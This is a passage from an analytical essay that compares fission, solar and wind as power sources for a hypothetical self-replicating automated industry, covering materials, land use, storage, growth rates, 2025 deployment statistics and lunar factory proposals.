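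Contamination could also affect the factories that make the chips. In the late 1970s, Intel traced errors in its memory chips to tiny amounts of uranium and thorium in their ceramic packages. A chip factory near a damaged reactor would need to clean its air, water and materials more thoroughly than one elsewhere, or its chips might become less reliable.

Accidents at the rate regulators now aim for would barely slow a large industry's growth. Vernon gives the American standard as one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 21,000 large reactors would have about two such accidents a year. If each one destroyed a site with four reactors, the fleet would lose 0.04% of its capacity annually. If lighter construction made accidents a hundred times as common, the loss would rise to 4% a year. A fleet that could otherwise double every year would then take about three weeks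 longer to double, but it would have to contain around 200 accidents a year.

A small industry with one site could lose all its power in a single accident. A large industry could also face widespread shutdowns if all its reactors shared a fault. In late 2021, inspectors found cracks in the pipes of a French reactor, and the owner, EDF, shut down several others to check them. French nuclear output fell by nearly a quarter in 2022, partly because of the repairs.

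Machines could start replacing the panels of a broken solar field at once, because there would be no radiation to damage their electronics. An industry that chose fission could limit its losses by using more than one reactor design and spreading its reactors across many sites, well away from its chip factories. It would then need more spare parts, more kinds of fuel and longer power lines.

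## Fission compared with solar and wind

Solar panels and wind turbines use no fuel, so an industry that relied on them would not need uranium mines or centrifuges. It would still have to make the panels and turbines, and some of their parts come from factories as specialised as those of the nuclear industry. It would also have to keep its furnaces and computers running after sunset or in calm weather.

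### What each would have to reproduce

| | Fission | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Reactor, steam generators, turbine, containment, fuel | Cells, glass, frames, mounts, cables, inverters | Tower, blades, bearings, generator, foundation, converter |
| Hardest items | Enriched fuel, heavy forgings, hafnium-free zirconium | Purified silicon, cells, power electronics | Magnets, main bearings, long blades |
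| Smallest useful unit | About 1 MWe (planned) | One panel, about 0.5 kW | One turbine, usually 3–6 MW on land |
| Order to power, with permits in place | 5 years or more | 6–18 months | 1–3 years |

A gigawatt of solar capacity consists of about two million nearly identical panels, so robots could build a solar farm by repeating a few simple tasks. A wind turbine has thousands of different parts, but most of the assembly takes place in factories. A large reactor has far more kinds of parts, and crews fit many of them together on site.

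The hardest parts of a solar power system to make are the cells and the inverters. Silicon for the cells starts as quartz, which an arc furnace turns into crude silicon at about 2,000°C. A chemical plant converts the crude silicon into a liquid compound, distils the compound and deposits silicon from it that is at least 99.9999% pure. Other machines grow crystals from this silicon, saw them into slices about 0.15 millimetres thick and add layers and contacts to make working cells. The inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, need power transistors and control chips.

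Most solar cells have silver contacts, which use roughly 10 tonnes of silver per gigawatt. Supplying the 18 terawatts considered earlier would take about 100,000 gigawatts of panels in sunny places. Those panels would need about a million tonnes of silver, more than the world's known reserves. Copper can replace silver, and some manufacturers have started to switch.

Wind turbines have different bottlenecks. Many offshore models use neodymium magnets, about 90% of which come from China, though turbines with gearboxes can use few or none. The main bearings can be several metres across and must carry uneven loads for decades. The longest blades exceed 100 metres, and workers still lay much of the fibreglass into the moulds by hand.

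An autonomously growing industry would need chips and electric motors for its robots whatever its power source. To make these, it would have to purify silicon to a higher standard than solar cells require and produce power transistors, magnets and bearings. Without fission, it would have little use for centrifuges, reactor-grade zirconium or fuel pellets. The overlap between making robots and making solar and wind equipment is the best closure argument for solar and wind, but it disappears if the industry imports its chips.

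The smallest unit of solar power is a single panel, which can start powering machines as soon as someone connects it, but the factories that make panels are much larger. A modern silicon plant makes tens of thousands of tonnes a year, and 20,000 tonnes is enough for about 10 GW of panels. An industry starting from a small seed would need a smaller plant than any manufacturer now has reason to build.

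**Time to power.** Factories make solar panels continuously, so buyers can often get them from stock. Permits and grid connections now delay many solar and wind projects for years, but an industry that built its own grid on land it controlled would avoid most of that wait.

### Materials

The claim that solar power needs far more material than nuclear power often comes from a 2015 US Department of Energy table, which the World Nuclear Association reproduces. The last column below gives newer solar figures for panels assumed to last 27 years and produce an average of 18% of their maximum output. These figures are calculated from the quantities per megawatt in *Quantifying mining requirement and waste for energy sustainability* (Ermakova, Sen and colleagues, 2025).

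| Tonnes per TWh | Nuclear, 2015 table | Wind, 2015 table | Solar, 2015 table | Solar, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and cement | 760 | 8,000 | 4,050 | 1,100 |
| Iron and steel | 165 | 1,920 | 7,900 | 1,300 |
| Glass | 0 | 92 | 2,700 | 1,600 |
| Aluminium | 0 | 35 | 680 | 450 |
| Copper | 3 | 23 | 850 | 160 |
| Silicon or silica | 0 | 0 | 57 | 160 |
| Total | about 930 | about 10,100 | about 16,200 | about 4,800 |

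The newer solar total is less than a third of the old one, and Breakthrough Institute's *Updated Mining Footprints and Raw Material Needs for Clean Energy* gives an even lower figure. It puts solar at 1,800 tonnes per TWh, offshore wind at 2,000, onshore wind at 7,100 and nuclear at 600 to 1,400. Our World in Data's *Low-carbon technologies need far less mining than fossil fuels* (2024) attributes the improvement in solar and wind to better design and efficiency. Different assumptions about sunlight and lifetime probably explain some of the gap between the two newer solar figures.

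Latitude Media reports in *Report clean tech mining is getting less extractive as efficiency improves* that the Breakthrough Institute leads a campaign to build more reactors. The institute's solar figure shows little sign of a bias towards nuclear, since it is much more favourable to solar than the one from Ermakova and colleagues. The institute also estimates that mining for nuclear power moves 30% as much rock per unit of electricity as mining for solar, and 23% as much as mining for onshore wind.

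Ermakova and colleagues also find that nuclear produces the least waste of the low-carbon sources, but their solar mining estimate looks unreliable. About 84% of it comes from indium and germanium, which ordinary silicon panels barely use. At their figure of 380 kilograms of indium per megawatt, the panels installed in 2025 would have needed more than 200 times the world's yearly indium output.

Figures per TWh spread a plant's materials over its whole life, but an industry that doubles every year or two has to supply all those materials at the start. Based on figures from Ermakova and colleagues, a solar farm that averages 1 GW contains about 1.1 million tonnes of material, while an older pressurized water reactor with the same average output contains about 240,000 tonnes. The solar farm therefore needs about five times as much material at the start, but more than ten times as much per unit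 of electricity over their lifetimes.

### Land

A solar farm in a sunny region produces roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over the year, so a steady gigawatt takes about 100 square kilometres. Wind farms produce 1 or 2 watts per square metre, though most of the land between turbines remains usable. A large nuclear plant takes up two or three square kilometres per gigawatt, not counting uranium mines.

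Solar farms averaging 18 terawatts would cover about 1.8 million square kilometres, an area the size of Libya and about 1.2% of the world's land. Reactors with the same output would need around 50,000 square kilometres, about the area of Slovakia. Wind farms would spread over 9 to 18 million square kilometres, which makes wind a poor choice as the main source for an industry that size. Land would not limit the first few doublings of a solar-powered industry in a desert, but it would matter in crowded places. Singapore uses an average of about 6.5 gigawatts of electricity, and supplying that from solar farms would take nearly 90% of its territory.

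### What steady power is worth

The main benefit of steady power is that expensive machines can run all the time. Suppose a factory could make a copy of itself in a year of continuous work. If it ran only for the six sunniest hours of each day, the copy would take four years.

Some industrial equipment has to run continuously. The molten contents of an aluminium smelter start to solidify after a few hours without power. In 2016, an outage of about five hours at the Portland smelter in Australia froze one of its production lines, which took months to repair. Glass furnaces stay hot for a decade or more between rebuilds. Chip plants are even more sensitive to outages, and a 13-minute power cut in 2019 disrupted memory chip production at Yokkaichi in Japan for weeks.

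A reactor alone does not provide that kind of reliability, because it can shut down without warning and has to refuel. Batteries respond within a fraction of a second, so a chip plant would need them whatever its main power source. Other machines, such as rock crushers and electrolysers, can run when solar power is available if they are cheap enough to leave idle the rest of the time.

Reactors can also supply heat directly. Water-cooled ones produce steam at close to 300°C, which is hot enough for drying, desalination and many chemical processes. China's HTR-PM heats its helium to 750°C. Cement kilns, glass furnaces and steelmaking need 1,400°C or more, so a nuclear-powered industry would have to heat them with electricity or by burning fuel. Concentrated sunlight can reach those temperatures directly, but only while the sun shines. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar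 System* (Ellery, 2025) gives about 1,500°C at 90% efficiency for lenses that focus sunlight.

### An allowance for storage

A fair comparison has to include enough storage to run a solar-powered factory overnight. A reasonable allowance is 16 hours of average demand, or 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for each gigawatt of steady power. Lithium-ion batteries take roughly 1 gigajoule of energy to make per kilowatt-hour of capacity, so making that many takes about 16 petajoules, or six months of the solar farm's output. Extra panels to cover battery losses add about another month. Together, the batteries and extra panels raise the energy payback time from one year to about 1.6 years.

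The table uses the earlier growth formula, where f is the reinvested share. The wind figures assume a payback time of nine months, which is within the usual published range, and don't include storage.

| System | Payback time | Construction time | Doubling time, f = 1 | Doubling time, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, low estimate | 6 weeks | 5 years | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Fission, high estimate | 11 months | 5 years | 1.8 years | 7.8 years |
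| Wind | 9 months | 1 year | 0.8 years | 5.5 years |
| Solar without storage | 1 year | 1 year | 1.0 years | 7.3 years |
| Solar with storage | 1.6 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 11 years |

At full reinvestment, solar with storage grows at a rate between the two estimates for fission. At 10% reinvestment, fission grows faster than solar under both estimates. A minimal solar design like Binder's, with a payback time of days, would grow faster than fission at that level, but nobody has built one.

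The world does not yet install batteries on this scale. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), by Ember, an energy research group that supports the move to clean power, estimates that 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries were installed worldwide in 2025. That was enough to move 14% of the year's new solar output to other times of day. The 16-hour allowance would have required nearly 1,200 gigawatt-hours for the same solar output. Battery deployment grew 46% in 2025, while costs fell 45%. At that growth rate, annual deployment would reach 1,200 gigawatt-hours in about four years.

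### What the world built in 2025

According to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, 4.4 GW of new reactors joined the grid in 2025, compared with an estimated 793 GW of solar and wind. Jim Green, who campaigns against nuclear power, uses this ratio of 180 to one in RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*. The ratio exaggerates the difference in electricity generated, because a gigawatt of reactors generates about seven times as much as a gigawatt of solar panels (Ihédate, 2026, *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*, an article for the same Status Report).

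| | New capacity in 2025 | Typical capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 647 GW | 12% | 78 GW |
| Wind | 167 GW | 27% | 45 GW |
| Nuclear | 4.4 GW | 84% | 3.7 GW |

The solar and wind capacities here are from Ember. After the correction, solar and wind together added about 33 times as much as nuclear. *RE capacity highlights 2026* (2026), from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), lists only 511 GW of new solar. Much of the difference arises because Ember measures the direct current that panels can produce, while many official statistics use the smaller alternating-current capacity of the inverters. The choice of measure doesn't affect how much electricity the panels produce.

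The comparison is similar for the change in actual generation. Solar output rose by 636 TWh in 2025, and solar and wind together rose by about 840 TWh, according to Ember. The combined increase was about 24 times the 35 TWh rise in nuclear output reported by the World Nuclear Association. Solar generation has been doubling about every three years.

Solar's next tenfold increase would equal eight times the world's reactor fleet, according to a calculation by *The Economist* repeated in an article in The Conversation. *The Economist* adds that this would take less time than it usually takes to build one reactor. At the pace it assumes, however, a tenfold increase takes ten years, so the time comparison holds for Vogtle 3 or Flamanville 3 but not for the average reactor.

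### Technology or policy?

The World Nuclear Association argues that nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2050 if governments kept their promises and adapted their rules and markets. RenewEconomy dismisses this as hype, partly because no projects have been identified for 542 GW of the projected growth. Neither argument establishes how much of the current gap between fission and solar and wind comes from the technology itself.

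China is a useful test because its government supports all three sources and its companies build reactors comparatively quickly. In 2025 it added 378 GW of solar, 119 GW of wind and 2.5 GW of nuclear. After the same correction, the ratio was about 37 to one, slightly higher than the world's, so hostile policy elsewhere cannot explain the whole gap. But 2025 was a slow year for reactor completions in China, which started building nine more. If it completed nine large reactors every year, the ratio would fall to about nine to one.

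History suggests that reactor technology allows much faster growth than this. At their peak in the 1980s, builders added about 32 GW of nuclear capacity a year, which at today's capacity factor would produce about 2.4% of the world's mid-1980s electricity supply. The solar and wind capacity added in 2025 would produce about 3.4% of today's supply. Relative to the size of the electricity system, builders in the 1980s therefore added nuclear generation about 70% as fast as builders added solar and wind generation in 2025.

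Costs also differ too much between countries for physics to explain the difference. Vogtle 3 and 4 cost about $14,000 per kilowatt, while estimates for recent Chinese reactors are around $3,000. Most of the present gap in deployment therefore seems to come from costs, organisation and government choices. Technology affects the trend mainly through solar's much higher learning rate.

Even with automation, solar would keep some institutional advantages, since governments would still have more reason to control enrichment than glass or silicon. Fission would also start from a smaller base. Solar panel factories already make hundreds of gigawatts a year, but World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* reports only 82 GWe of reactors under construction. Finishing all of them within five years would add an average of about 16 GWe a year.

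### Unfinished plants and broken plants

A reactor that is 90% complete generates no electricity. Construction of Mochovce 4 in Slovakia began in 1985 and was still under way at the start of 2026, according to Ihédate. Argentina started building CAREM, a 32 MWe reactor, in 2014 and abandoned it in 2025.

A solar farm can start producing as soon as crews have connected the first section. If a one-year project consists of 12 sections, each of which takes a month to build and then starts generating, the doubling time at full reinvestment falls from 12 months to less than nine. If work stops halfway, half the farm can still run. Wind farms have the same advantage because their turbines can start generating one at a time.

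The risk is greatest for a nuclear industry that grows quickly, because it could have 31 unfinished reactors for each working one. A design fault, a shortage of one part or a government order could leave most of its investment useless.

Solar's dispersal also limits the damage from an attack. Destroying a hectare of a 100-square-kilometre solar field would remove only about a ten-thousandth of its output, while a successful strike on a reactor could stop a gigawatt. Reactors also depend on the grid for normal cooling, and more than ten attacks in 2025 hit substations that serve Ukrainian nuclear plants. According to Green's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* in The Ecologist, countries have repeatedly bombed nuclear sites to prevent the spread of weapons, including in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. An automated industry with its own enrichment plants could attract similar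 strikes.

Solar farms also have weaknesses. Panels are fragile, hard to hide and impossible to bury, and their electricity often passes through a few large transformers. A software fault could shut down every inverter of one type. Smoke from a nuclear war could dim the sun over whole continents, while a reactor with fuel in its core could keep running.

Governments that wanted to stop an autonomous industry would probably find fission easier to control than solar, because they could cut off the reactors' fuel supply. Solar farms need no fuel, so governments would have to disconnect them or take control of them.

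### How lunar factory studies chose

Designers of self-replicating factories for the Moon have disagreed about power. The design in the 1980s NASA study used solar power. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a lightweight roof of solar cells three or four metres above the factory floor, which would spread outward as the factory grew. Robots would put up a small temporary array, pave the site by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight, and then assemble the main roof.

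The factory's roof, a disc 120 metres across, would receive about 15 megawatts of sunlight on the Moon when the sun is overhead, so covering it with solar cells of 11% efficiency could supply the required 1.7 megawatts. The design also included a 7-ton chip-making plant that would use about 20 kilowatts. A factory able to make chips could plausibly make solar cells too.

Solar power is difficult to use on the Moon because night lasts about two weeks at most sites. Running a 1.7-megawatt factory through the night would take 600 megawatt-hours of storage. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries would weigh 3,000 tonnes, 30 times as much as the factory. The factory could instead stop work for half of each month, move near a pole, where some high ground has sunlight most of the time, or bring in power from elsewhere.

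Other lunar proposals also relied on solar power. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1990s plan by David Criswell in which machines would use lunar material to build solar collectors on opposite sides of the Moon, and the collectors would beam power to Earth. In 1998, Alex Ignatiev and colleagues proposed a lunar solar-cell factory that would make its own power supply but not the rest of its equipment.

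Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, uses closure to argue for fission. Ellery says a self-replicating system should use simple technology made from common materials, and that a reactor can run through the lunar night. The proposed design is a Magnox reactor, the type used at Calder Hall and Wylfa. It is named after the magnesium alloy around its fuel. Lunar minerals contain the magnesium and iron needed to build it, and meteorites could supply nickel. Each 20-tonne factory module would need 2 megawatts of electricity, as much as a 100-by-100-metre solar array could produce in full sunlight.

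The reactor avoids semiconductors in its main parts, but its large core would be hard to make on the Moon. Even Chicago Pile-1, which produced almost no power, contained about 330 tonnes of graphite and 40 tonnes of uranium. Lunar soil contains about 100 parts per million of carbon, so making that much graphite would require processing at least 3.3 million tonnes of soil. Ellery suggests carbon-rich meteorites as another source.

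Uranium would be scarcer still. Ellery gives an average of about 0.3 parts per million on the Moon and up to 2 in the richest mapped region. Unless miners found a concentrated deposit, 40 tonnes of uranium would require at least 20 million tonnes of soil from that region. Ellery therefore favours turning the more abundant thorium into uranium-233, which can sustain a chain reaction, but starting that process requires neutrons from existing fissile fuel. An imported reactor would suit a small lunar factory much better, and it could run the factory at night while robots made solar cells for later growth.

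### Where fission is strongest

Fission is also attractive on Earth in places with dark winters. Ember notes that a solar panel in Egypt produces about twice as much electricity as one in Germany, and the difference is larger in winter. Only about 2% of Germany's yearly solar output comes in December, so a solar farm sized to meet steady demand in that month needs about four times as many panels as one sized for the yearly average. If this raised the payback time from one year to four, a fleet of such farms would take 3.1 years to double even at full reinvestment, without counting storage, while a reactor fleet would take 0.9 to 1.8 years. Wind would narrow the gap, since northern winters are usually windy, and factories could use the summer solar surplus for work that can wait.

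Fission also compares well with solar and wind when an industry can spare little electricity for growth. Kessides and Wade based their argument for nuclear power largely on this advantage. The advantage depends on reactors having a short energy payback time or on solar needing storage.

### Combining them

Supporters of mixed systems want reactors to supply a constant minimum of power while solar and wind provide cheaper electricity when they can. Ermakova and colleagues, citing work by the International Renewable Energy Agency, write that reaching net-zero emissions will take both nuclear and renewable power.

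An industry that uses an average of 10 GW might need 2 GW of that for chip plants, smelters and computers that must not stop. Keeping those running through a dark, windless week would take 336 gigawatt-hours of batteries, more than the world installed in 2025. A few reactors could supply the same 2 GW, with a spare to cover refuelling and faults. Solar panels could then supply most of the growth, and much of the remaining machinery could slow down in bad weather.

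The drawback of this arrangement is that an industry with full closure would have to reproduce two power systems instead of one. A mixed industry on Earth could start with imported reactors and make only solar panels for itself, much as Metzger and colleagues propose that a space industry begin with simple equipment that cannot copy itself and develop full self-replication later. Once the first cores were in place, 1,000 tonnes of enriched uranium would run two gigawatts of reactors for two decades. If the industry added no more reactors, their share of its power would halve with each doubling, and it would eventually have to build more or find another way to get enough power during the dark weeks.
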